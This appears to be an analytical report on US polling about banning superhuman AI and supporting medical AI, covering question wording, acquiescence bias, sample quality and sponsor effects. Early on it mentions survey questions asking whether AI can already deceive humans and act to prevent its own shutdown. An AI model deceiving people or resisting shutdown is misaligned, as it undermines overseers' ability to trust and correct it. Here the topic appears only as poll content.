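At least 63% of the high scorers must have given both answers. Sampling error is unlikely to bring that below half, since there were about 480 high scorers and each of their percentages has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. Among the low scorers, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from a small minority to nearly half.

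The score partly measures worry, so it doesn't show that people come to hold the split view as they learn about AI. Two of the questions were whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can already act to prevent its own shutdown, and Bryson Gillette counted yes as the correct answer to both. Someone who believes AI can do these things therefore scores higher, and also has more reason to want superhuman AI held back.

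The low scorers also gave fewer strong answers of every kind. Among them, 48% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers. Part of the pattern in the table may come from people who have thought little about the subject and were less willing to call anything a good reason.

Dividing adults by knowledge barely changes the estimate for the whole population. If the two opinions were unrelated within each group, 53% of all adults would hold both, the same share as when they aren't divided. The published results by knowledge therefore can't replace a count of the people who gave both answers.

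### Supporting a pause and ordinary regulation at once

The 64% support for an immediate pause comes from a list of policies that respondents rated one at a time. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had the most support, at 73%, and the Future of Life Institute reports about the same support for regulation like that of pharmaceuticals. Regulation like that of software came third, ahead of the pause.

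Respondents could support as many of these as they liked. The pause had 64% support and software-style regulation ranked above it, so at least 28% of respondents must have supported both. At least 37% supported both a pause and slow, heavily regulated development.

The second combination is easy to understand, since someone may want a pause first and strict rules afterwards. The first is harder to explain, because companies usually release software without asking permission and fix problems later, which is almost the opposite of stopping until a product is proven safe. Some respondents may have read "regulation like software" as just "regulation". Others may have supported anything that sounded like control.

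Some answers suggest that a few people supported nearly everything. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular policy, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have backed both. Among the low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone would make up about 6% of all adults, more than the 5% whom the Future of Life Institute counts as favouring fast, unregulated development, based on the question that allowed only one answer.

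The 64% who supported a pause were therefore not choosing it over medical progress or anything else. Many of them would be equally happy with rules that let companies continue. The question about how to develop superhuman AI is better evidence of public support for a halt, because respondents had to choose one position.

The groups most drawn to a pause seem to be among the less hopeful about medical AI. The pause was the second most popular policy among people with household incomes below $50,000 and the third among women, but it wasn't in the top three among men or people with incomes above $100,000. In Pew's 2026 survey, women and lower-income adults were less likely to expect AI to improve patients' health. This pattern would keep the overlap between support for a pause and hope for medical AI below its maximum. The evidence is weak, though, because these are only ranks, and the difference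 in actual support could be small.

### Medical hope without general optimism

Several surveys show that high hopes for AI in medical research extend well beyond AI enthusiasts, so the split view could be common. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel what impact AI would have over the next ten years. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For the US economy, 19% expected a positive impact and 38% a negative one.

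At least 38% of these adults were therefore positive about medical research but not about the economy. Half of those who were hopeful about medical research expected a very positive impact, so this isn't just a mild preference for the more agreeable option.

Quinnipiac University (2025) found something similar in April 2025. In its poll, 59% thought AI would do more good than harm for medical advances, but only 32% thought so for education, so at least 27% held this view of medicine but not of education. The Future of Life Institute reports that 69% in the same poll thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so at least 28% both wanted more regulation and thought AI would do more good than harm for medical advances. Wanting more regulation is a much weaker position than wanting a ban, and someone could hold it precisely because they want medical AI to be safe enough to use.

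These findings weaken the suspicion that the people who hope for medical discoveries from AI and the people who fear AI are separate groups, though they don't show that the hopeful support a ban. The suspicion had some basis, because Pew found that people who are more concerned than excited about AI are far less likely to use chatbots for their health. But people can avoid asking a chatbot about their own health and still hope that AI will help discover new drugs.

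### What the CBS News poll says about stopping AI

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026 (margin of error 2.5 points). According to CBS News, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI development altogether. The pollsters link this reluctance to hopes for medical discoveries and concerns about competition.

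The article gives no percentages for these findings, so it's unclear how many people "very few" means or how much more reluctant the medical optimists were than everyone else. The result also seems hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's poll a week later, in which 30% wanted companies to stop. Quinnipiac asked about a halt that would last only until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated, while a plain question about stopping AI sounds permanent and covers all AI. Differences like these could explain most of the gap.

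Many people want AI to slow down but not stop. The Los Angeles Times report on the Associated Press-NORC Center's September survey quotes one person who finds AI "wonderful for certain applications" but fears that people will overuse it.

Politicians on both sides of the debate over a ban could use the link that CBS News describes. A supporter might add a medical exemption to persuade reluctant voters, while an opponent might warn that the ban would delay cures. If people really do oppose a halt because they want new treatments, that warning should reduce support for the ban, and a credible exemption should restore some of it.

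Both predictions fail if something else explains the link. Someone who likes AI in general will probably expect medical discoveries from it and oppose stopping it. An exemption wouldn't win this person over, because medicine isn't their main reason for opposing a stop. The Annenberg results suggest that general enthusiasm doesn't fully explain the link, since many people who are hopeful about medical research are not hopeful about AI's effect on the economy. But the people most opposed to stopping AI could still be the general enthusiasts.

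The CBS News question was also about AI as a whole, including the narrow medical tools that a ban on superhuman AI would mostly leave legal. Someone who wants those tools has good reason to oppose stopping all AI, but much less reason to oppose banning only superhuman AI.

The Future of Life Institute's survey gives a rough idea of how much either politician could gain. An exemption can only win over the 36% of adults who don't already want to hold back superhuman AI. That group includes the 16% of adults who accept development under current conditions and will be hard to persuade. This leaves at most 20% of adults, whose answers were ambiguous or unsure, and some of them may not care about medicine.

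The opponent could appeal to a larger group. At least 47% of adults would hold back superhuman AI and also call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so a warning about lost cures could draw on something they already believe. The warning would probably also sound plausible, since 71% of the 2,064 adults in a May 2026 survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov said that AI companies are trying to make scientific and medical advances. The share was 79% among people aged 65 and over, who also tend to be more supportive of holding back superhuman AI.

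Some evidence suggests that these supporters wouldn't easily change their minds. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents could endorse curing diseases, ending aging and solving all major scientific challenges, and 64% still wanted superhuman AI delayed or never developed. In the polls that asked about a ban on superhuman AI without such a list, support was 60% to 63%. Thinking about the benefits doesn't seem to have reduced support much, at least when people also thought about the risks.

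That evidence is limited because people can call a cure a good reason to develop AI without having been told that their own position would delay it. The 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first may have expected to get the cures anyway, only later, and might react differently to an estimate of the delay.

### The missing cross-tabulation

A single table could show how many people want to ban superhuman AI but support medical AI. Its rows would give people's positions on superhuman AI, and its columns would show whether the same people support AI that can only do medical tasks, such as reading scans or searching for drugs. Separate rows for "never" and "only after confirmation of safety" would show the overlap for each kind of ban.

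The Future of Life Institute's survey could supply part of this table, using the question about curing diseases in place of the one about narrow tools. This would reduce the range of 47% to 64% to one number. But that number would still describe people who like the goal of curing diseases, who may not want narrow medical AI. Bryson Gillette's report breaks down its results by characteristics such as party, age and knowledge of AI, but doesn't show how positions on superhuman AI relate to answers about curing diseases. It is unclear whether the individual answers are public.

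Other surveys have the same problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a second wave of 1,320 adults in June and July. Its tables break down the results by party, AI use and age, but not by whether people are hopeful about medical research.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked the same people about AI's risks and benefits. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction and 34% saw a big chance that it will make everyday tasks easier. These percentages alone don't show whether the two groups were entirely different people or almost exactly the same ones.

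Public data could answer some of these questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) lists public-use files for the Associated Press-NORC survey. If those files include each person's answers, a researcher could check whether people who say AI is developing too fast also want the government to promote technological innovation. Support for innovation is only a distant proxy for support for medical AI, though, and it is unclear whether the files include anything closer.

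### A ban with the exemption in the question

Even a complete table of how the same people answered both questions would not show what voters think of exempting medical AI from a ban. Someone may want both a ban and medical AI without having considered whether one law can deliver both. The most direct test would be to ask about a ban that includes the exemption, but it is unclear whether any pollster has done this.

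In a good version of such a survey, the pollster would randomly divide respondents into four groups and ask each about the same ban on superhuman AI. The first group would read nothing about medicine. The second would read that the ban exempts programs that can do only medical tasks. The third would read that it exempts any system, however powerful, as long as its owner uses it only for medicine. The fourth would read that the ban might delay some medical treatments.

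Because respondents are randomly assigned a version, any sizeable difference in support would come from the wording. A tendency to agree with everything would raise support about equally in all four groups, so it would largely cancel out. For a 5-point difference to exceed the margin of error, each group would need about 770 people, or around 3,100 in total. Most of the polls on a ban had fewer respondents than that, but YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about a pause in April 2023.

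If support differs little between the first two groups, voters may not care about medicine, or they may already assume that a ban on superhuman AI would leave medical tools alone. The fourth group would help to distinguish these explanations. If support fell sharply in that group but didn't rise with the exemption for narrow tools, many people's support for the ban would depend on the belief that patients would lose nothing.

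The third group could produce the most difficult result for the ban's supporters. If the exemption for any medical use proved more popular than the one for narrow tools, voters would be favoring a law that lets companies build superhuman AI for medicine.

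## Whether answers change with wording and information

Small changes to a question can change many answers, especially when people know little about the subject. Survey researchers learned this long before anyone polled on superhuman AI, and their experiments help in judging how far to trust polls about banning it.

### People who answer without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. The 65% figure is what would result if 30% of people had a fixed opinion and the other 70% answered at random, since half of that 70% would repeat their earlier answer by chance. Converse concluded that many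 people who answer such questions have no real opinion on them.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a law almost nobody had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion, but only about 10% did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981).

Superhuman AI is better known than that law, but most people have never had to decide whether to ban it, so some of the answers are probably guesses. Random guessing can't turn a minority into a majority, because it pulls every result towards 50%. Suppose 63% of respondents say they support a ban, and half of all respondents guessed at random. The guessers contribute 25 points and the other half contribute 38, so 76% of the people with a real opinion support the ban.

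People without an opinion may lean towards yes, which would inflate support for the ban. If half of respondents have no opinion and 80% of them say yes, they account for 40 of the 63 percentage points of support, and only 46% of people with a real opinion support the ban.

### Agreeing, forbidding and not allowing

Schuman and Presser measured this lean by giving random groups opposite statements. In one group, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another, 56.8% agreed with the reverse. Those shares add up to 116.4%, so roughly one person in six would have agreed with either statement. A third group had to choose between the two, and only 46.4% blamed individuals. So asking people whether they agreed produced a majority of about 60% for a view that most people rejected when they saw the alternative. Support for a ban on superhuman AI is also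 about 60%.

Their other well-known experiment points in the opposite direction. In 1940 the pollster Donald Rugg found that 46% of Americans thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 62% thought it should "not allow" them. The two policies are the same in practice, but "forbid" seems to sound harsher. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, when far fewer people wanted to suppress such speeches, and still found a gap of at least 15 points.

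These results lead to three predictions about superhuman AI:

- More people will agree with a proposed ban than will choose it over a stated alternative.
- Fewer people will support a ban that the pollster calls a "ban" or "prohibition" than one described as not allowing companies to build something.
- An explicit "no opinion" option will reduce both support and opposition.

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The agree format pushes support up and the harsh verb "banning" pushes it down, so the 63% could be too high or too low. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% agreed that companies "should not build" such systems until they can demonstrate control. There the agree format and the mild verb both push support up, which may be one more reason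 the figure is so much higher.

The prediction about verbs is the least certain, because the original experiment was about free speech, which Americans strongly oppose forbidding on principle. They may not be as reluctant to forbid a machine. It is unclear whether any pollster has tested this by asking a random half of a sample about banning superhuman AI and the other half about not allowing it.

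### What "until proven safe" can mean

People who disagree about superhuman AI can give the same answer when a question includes a condition such as "until proven safe." The table shows how three such people might answer four questions.

| View | Ban it until proven safe? | Ban it permanently? | Build it next year if scientists agree that it's safe? | Keep the ban if proof takes 30 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
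| Wants a permanent ban | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants proper testing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks companies will soon pass the test | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps not |

People who want a permanent ban can accept the condition because they expect nobody will ever meet it. People who want testing take the condition literally and don't know how the test will turn out. People who think companies are about to pass the test see the ban as a short delay and may be looking forward to the result. Only the question about proof in the distant future distinguishes the last two groups.

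In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% would wait until it was confirmed safe. The 34% could be any mix of people who want testing and people who expect that confirmation to come quickly.

The second kind of person may be common among supporters of a ban. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 62.9% supported the ban and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Some of them probably agreed with every statement, but the rest have a reason to think that the condition can be met.

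These differences would matter once a company claimed to have proof. Many people who want testing would drop their support for the ban if they believed the claim, while those who want a permanent ban would still support it. Because each respondent decides what counts as proof and who has to accept it, the poll can't show how many supporters the ban would lose.

The condition also makes it awkward to say no. Opponents of the ban have to support building something before anyone has shown that it is safe, which few people like to do. A pollster could test how much this matters by asking half the sample whether companies should be allowed to build superhuman AI "unless it is proven dangerous". Anyone with a firm view on who should bear the burden of proof would accept one rule and reject the other, so majorities for both would mean that many people have no firm view.

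### Two versions of the pause question

The Sentience Institute's survey asked whether respondents would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and it introduced the question in two ways. One introduction said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". The other said that critics of the letter expected AI research to "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society". Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) give the full text of both versions in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*.

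Pauketat, Ladak, Manoli and Anthis (2024) report that support for a ban on superhuman AI was 69.1% after the supporters' argument, a warning, and 65.9% after the critics' argument, a promise of benefits, a difference of only 3.2 points.

The institute appears to have asked everyone both questions instead of giving each to a random half, so this was not a strict experiment. Someone who had just supported a pause may have supported it again to be consistent, despite the new argument, which would make the difference smaller than it would be between separate groups. The 3.2-point difference could also be due to chance. With the same people answering twice, it exceeds the margin of error only if fewer than about three in ten changed sides between the versions.

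The critics' argument was also mild. It was about the future benefits of AI research in general, without any specific benefit that the pause would delay, and half a year is a short delay for most things. The result is good evidence that the 69% did not depend on the supporters' argument, but much weaker evidence about how people would react to hearing that a permanent ban would lead to deaths.

### How much acquiescence there is in AI answers

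The same survey included a pair of opposite statements, which makes it possible to estimate acquiescence directly. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. The shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents agreed with both statements. If those 8% did so automatically and everyone else answered sincerely, 63 of the remaining 92 percentage points supported the regulation. That is 68%, slightly below the original 71%.

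*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports average answers to the same statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for supporting the regulation and 3.40 for opposing it. If everyone had answered the two consistently, the averages would add up to 8, but they add up to 8.30. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, therefore added about 0.15 to each average. Average support was 0.90 above the midpoint of 4, so about a sixth of that apparent support came from the agree/disagree format.

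The statement about banning smarter-than-human AI had no opposite version, but its average of 4.66 would still be well above the midpoint after a correction of the same size. If 8% of respondents agreed with it automatically, 55% genuinely supported the ban, which is 60% of the remaining 92%. The true correction could be larger, because people may agree more readily with statements about something as unfamiliar as artificial general intelligence.

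Another detail of the survey reduces support more. Pauketat and colleagues calculated agreement with the ban among people who had an opinion, and left out the rest. The 62.9% is therefore a share of the opinion-holders, not of all adults. If a tenth of respondents had no opinion, 57% of all respondents supported the ban, and the share falls below half only if more than about a fifth had none. Removing the 8 points of automatic agreement as well would bring it down to about half of all respondents. (Percentages in the pause questions include everyone, so they need no such adjustment. Any overlap calculated from two of the agreement percentages is only approximate, because each leaves out different people.)

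### Whether people mean what they say about bans

Bullock and colleagues also tested whether people answered consistently about different bans. They averaged each person's answers on banning smarter-than-human AI, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The three items had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers move together) of 0.79, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between pairs of items. Random answers would give a correlation near zero, so most people who supported one of these bans were not answering at random.

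Automatic agreement could produce such a correlation, since all three statements begin with "I support". But the researchers built a similar index for slowing down AI from two statements in favor and the one against, which they reverse-scored. Someone who agrees with everything scores high on the first two and low on the third, which lowers alpha. Alpha was still 0.77, almost as high as for the bans, which is a good sign that most people paid attention to what the statements proposed.

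Two other results count against acquiescence as the main explanation. People who agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots" were less likely to support the bans (a correlation of −0.38), whereas automatic agreement would have pushed the correlation upwards. Support for the bans also did not vary with education, although acquiescence tends to be more common among people with less schooling.

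Support for the bans was most strongly linked to how dangerous people thought AI was. In a statistical model that also included trust and demographic characteristics, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.59 standard deviations in support (the standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). A one-standard-deviation rise in trust in AI systems went with a fall of 0.16 standard deviations. Demographic characteristics alone explained 6% of the variation in support, adding trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

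This doesn't prove that fear causes support for a ban. Bullock and colleagues measured both in one survey focused on AI risks, and they warn that this context may have influenced the answers. Some of the risk statements also ask whether people agree, as the ban questions do, which inflates the link between them. Still, the results are consistent with people having a rough attitude towards AI and applying it to whatever question comes up. Such people are not guessing, but they may not have thought about the particular law that the pollster describes.

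### Human-like descriptions and warnings

If people's answers depend on their attitudes towards AI, the way a text describes AI might change those answers. News articles and campaign material often give AI human traits, for example by saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers' views of AI. They recruited Americans from the Prolific panel between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

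Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Of these participants, 366 read articles that described language models or recommendation systems in human terms, and another 352 read the same content with the human-like wording removed. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Two were about whether AI will match or surpass human doctors at managing medical treatment within 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer an AI system to a human doctor.

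Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's answers changed. They reported Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across both kinds of technology, the data favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on every outcome but one, including both questions about doctors and the questions about loss of control. The exception was expectations about AI teachers, where the result was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results on control and on AI's medical competence were also inconclusive, so the finding is less certain for the systems people now use most.

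The remaining 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive. The data were about 147,000 times more likely under a real change than under no change (the Bayes factor). They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, which includes the questions about doctors, changed little or not at all. Frightening articles can apparently worsen people's general view of AI without changing how good they expect it to be at skilled work.

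A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so 147,000 doesn't mean that opinions changed enormously. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and that analysis had no comparison group for the warned participants. Some of the change could therefore come from the different questions. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

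The experiment included no question about a ban, but the drop in confidence would matter for a poll on a ban "until proven safe". Someone who stops believing in safety tests may go from expecting a short delay to expecting a permanent ban, and would answer yes both times. Such a poll could fail to show a large change in what the ban's supporters want.

### Hearing both sides before answering

In its surveys, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to help people who lack an opinion form one. Respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and only then say whether they favour it. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Experts from each side of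 the debate reviewed the material.

The main proposal in Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that AI programs that make important decisions about people, including in health care, should have to pass a test run by the government or an independent body before general use. The full questionnaire, included in the report, gave respondents five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with between 59% and 69% for each opposing argument. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

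One argument for testing, which 83% found convincing, was that the government shouldn't just react after AI has caused harm. 60% found the opposing argument convincing, that the government should intervene only when there is clear evidence of a problem and that too much caution could deprive people of many of AI's benefits. At least 43% therefore found both convincing, although the two arguments put the burden of proof on opposite sides. That is roughly what one would expect if many people have no firm view on where the burden should fall.

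Between 33% and 47% of respondents found each supporting argument "very" convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for each opposing argument. The favour-or-oppose question does not measure how strongly people supported the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated it above 5, the score the survey labelled "just tolerable". At least 9% of respondents therefore favoured the proposal but considered it no better than tolerable.

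Party differences suggest that a general readiness to agree also affected these answers. No group was less convinced than independents by any of the ten arguments, for or against, and 63% of independents favoured testing, compared with 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. If independents had simply been more sceptical of regulation, they should have found the arguments against it more convincing. Half of them had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI, which may have made them less willing to endorse anything.

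Many respondents supported testing even after reading the case against it. At least 39% found the argument about lost innovation and benefits convincing and still favoured testing. But the survey asked whether they favoured testing only after presenting the arguments, so it can't show how many people changed their minds while reading.

The survey is also less useful for medical AI than its briefing suggests. The briefing told everyone that AI may create life-saving drugs and detect tumours earlier than doctors can, but none of the five opposing arguments discussed patients. The only argument about health care was a supporting one, that insurers had used AI to reject claims for needed treatment, and 82% found it convincing. Respondents thus approved of testing after reading about AI's medical benefits, but without being told that testing might delay a treatment.

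The survey also did not include a ban on superhuman AI. The closest proposal was an international treaty to ban weapons that can decide to fire without a human, which 74% favoured and 26% opposed. Before answering, respondents read the argument that countries or terrorists outside the treaty would gain an advantage and that AI weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Since 60% found it convincing, at least 34% found it convincing and still favoured the treaty. A ban on one kind of AI can therefore keep a large majority after people hear that rivals could gain an advantage. Weapons may be a special case, because few people expect to benefit personally from an autonomous weapon, whereas many hope that AI will help cure diseases.

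### Lost cures and competition with China

The Maryland results are better evidence of what people would think after hearing both sides presented fairly than of how they would vote after a campaign. During a campaign, voters hear some messages many times and others never, often from politicians they already like or dislike. They don't spend 20 minutes reading expert-approved summaries, and the two sides don't get equal space.

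In a message test, one random group reads a single argument and another reads none, which is closer to how a campaign works. No published poll appears to have used this method to test how a message about lost cures or about China would change support for a ban on superhuman AI, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Support for a ban on superhuman AI alone was 60% to 63%, so a message would have to lower it by more than 10 points to remove the majority. The critics' argument in the pause question changed the result by about 3 points. By contrast, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was strict rules instead of no rules. Opponents of a ban may therefore do better by offering strict rules than by promising benefits, although a message that named a disease and gave a number of deaths would be much stronger than the vague benefits in the pause question.

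The findings of Bullock and colleagues suggest another reason that a message about cures might reduce support for a ban less than its sponsors hope. Support for bans is closely tied to perceived danger, and hearing that AI could cure cancer doesn't make it seem safer. People could believe the message, regret the loss and still want the ban. The message should work best on people who see only a moderate danger and on those who had assumed that patients would lose nothing under a ban.

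Competition with China gives even people who fear AI a reason to oppose a purely national ban such as the Sanders–Casar bill. Supporters of a ban could respond by proposing a treaty, and the 74% support for the weapons treaty suggests that many people would accept one.

Supporters of a ban would also respond to the message about cures, probably by pointing out that narrow medical tools would stay legal. When people hear both sides at once, the arguments tend to offset each other. But in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when days or weeks separate competing messages, most people give more weight to the one they heard last. A campaign that warned of lost cures just before a vote could therefore reduce support for a ban more than would be expected from a survey that gave both sides equal time.

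## Samples, sponsors and change over time

Most of the evidence of public support for a ban on superhuman AI comes from volunteers on online panels, who answered questions that campaign groups had paid for. Most of the evidence on medical AI comes from random samples and from pollsters that take no position on AI policy. If people seem keener to restrict superhuman AI than medical AI, the reason could be the difference in subject, sample or sponsor.

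### Who answers the polls

Pew Research Center, the Associated Press-NORC Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center all use probability-based panels, which people can join only if invited. Most people ignore the invitation or drop out later, so those who answer a typical Pew survey are about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to reach.

Pollsters weight their samples to correct for some of this. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the 2024 presidential vote among the characteristics it corrects for, and the AI Policy Institute corrects for it too. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 42% of the institute's July 2023 sample supported Donald Trump, 47% supported Joe Biden, and 73% were white. Those shares could all match the electorate even if the panel's members were unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI.

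The Future of Life Institute's survey, which reached people by text message and through a panel, falls somewhere in between. The people it texted didn't volunteer to be contacted, but few people reply to texts from strangers.

| Organisation | How it finds respondents | Campaigns on AI policy? | What it has asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Opt-in panels | Yes | Bans, safety standards |
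| ControlAI | YouGov's opt-in panel | Yes | Bans, in Britain |
| Future of Life Institute | Text messages and a panel | Yes | Superhuman AI, reasons to build AI |
| CBS News | YouGov's opt-in panel | No | Slowing or stopping AI, medical hopes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Random phone numbers | No | Slowing or stopping AI, reading scans |
| Pew Research Center | Random panel | No | Drug research, health care |
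| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Random panel | No | Regulation, medical research |
| AP-NORC | Random panel | No | Pace of AI, government priorities |

None of the campaign groups in the table uses a random panel, so comparing their results with Pew's can't separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the sample. Comparing CBS News with ControlAI helps a little, because they use the same panel company but CBS News isn't a campaign group.

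### What a margin of error leaves out

The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not. It also shrinks as the sample grows, whether or not the volunteers are typical. YouGov's survey of 20,810 people on a six-month pause has a margin of about 0.7 points, but support was 11 points lower when YouGov asked a smaller sample with different text later that month.

*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), by Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of Pew, checked survey answers against reliable figures, mostly from government sources, on 28 topics such as smoking and health insurance. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. Errors on matters of fact may not carry over to opinions about AI, but they give a rough idea of scale. A 63% majority for a ban would remain a majority after an error of 5.8 points, but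 a lead such as the 47% to 38% for regulated data centers over a ban on new ones might disappear.

Published margins of error also appear to differ in whether they account for weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a margin of 3.5 points for its 1,320 respondents, which accounts for weighting. The formula for a simple random sample would give 2.7. The weighting has a design effect of 1.67, so the 1,320 respondents provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 790. The Future of Life Institute's margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 people is exactly what the simple formula gives, so it appears not to account for weighting. With Annenberg's design effect, it would be 2.8.

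### Careless and false answers

People who take surveys for money sometimes click through without reading, or lie about themselves to qualify. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Courtney Kennedy and colleagues at Pew looked for such respondents in six online sources and found them in roughly 4% to 7% of interviews from opt-in sources and about 1% from panels recruited by address. These respondents tended to choose the positive answer whatever the question, rather than answering at random.

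Attention checks, the usual defence against bogus respondents, work poorly. In the same study, 84% of the bogus respondents passed one. The AI Policy Institute uses such checks, so it probably still fails to screen out most bogus respondents.

A few false answers distort estimates of support for a rare opinion much more than for a popular proposal. Suppose 5% of respondents say yes to everything. If a poll finds 63% support for a ban, support among the sincere respondents is 61%. But an opinion that only 1% of sincere respondents hold would appear to have 6% support. Pew's *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (2024) describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the statement to its own random panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

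Small percentages in the opt-in polls on AI deserve the most suspicion, as do any results for young adults alone. In *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts suspects that false answers are fairly common in surveys on AI. It points to three polls in which 6%, 10% and 22% said that AI was already smarter than humans. Some of those people may have meant it or read the question differently, as AI Impacts notes about the 22%. At the rates Kennedy and colleagues found, false answers would add only a few points to the split view, too few to make a small overlap look large.

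### What a sponsor can change

A sponsor can influence what the public hears without tampering with the numbers, because it decides what to ask and approves the wording. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, for example, left out medicine and described its options unevenly.

Headlines can also oversimplify poll results. The institute shared its September 2023 poll, in which 63% of voters supported preventing superintelligence, with Vox first. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* told readers that Americans say "a firm 'no thank you'", although more than a third of the voters had not given that answer. Five of the poll's questions tested the argument that the United States should build powerful AI before China does. A sponsor who expects to face an argument in Congress has good reason to test it repeatedly, but the public then learns less about other arguments, such as the claim that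 a ban would mean lost cures.

Independent pollsters also choose which results to emphasize. The Quinnipiac University Poll used its headline to report that 73% of respondents are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That total combines the 38% who are very concerned with the 35% who are somewhat concerned. When asked which worries them more, 52% of the same respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

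AI Impacts calls the AI Policy Institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may also have agendas. Poll results are most credible when they go against the sponsor's preferences. For example, a poll by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues against strict technology rules, found low British support for trying to create superintelligence.

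Independent polls on the speed of AI have produced results similar to those of the campaigners' polls. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center in September 2026 that AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for The Economist a few months earlier, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters say the same about the use of AI. The 72% support for slowing AI down in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll was therefore not just a result of who sponsored it.

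There is much less independent evidence on a ban. Independent pollsters have asked about stopping AI in general and found less support (30% in Quinnipiac's poll and "very few" according to CBS News). *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 26.5% agreed that it is wrong to create AI whatever its benefits and 49.5% disagreed. These questions all go much further than a ban on superhuman AI, and it is unclear whether any independent pollster has asked a random sample about that narrower proposal. A single question on Pew's panel would do more to settle claim 1 than several more polls by campaign groups.

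### Concern since 2021

Concern about AI is well above its 2021 level, but it hasn't climbed steadily. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited. The figure was already 50% in June 2025, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*, and a 2-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the increase came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and August 2023, when Pew's figure rose from 38% to 52%.

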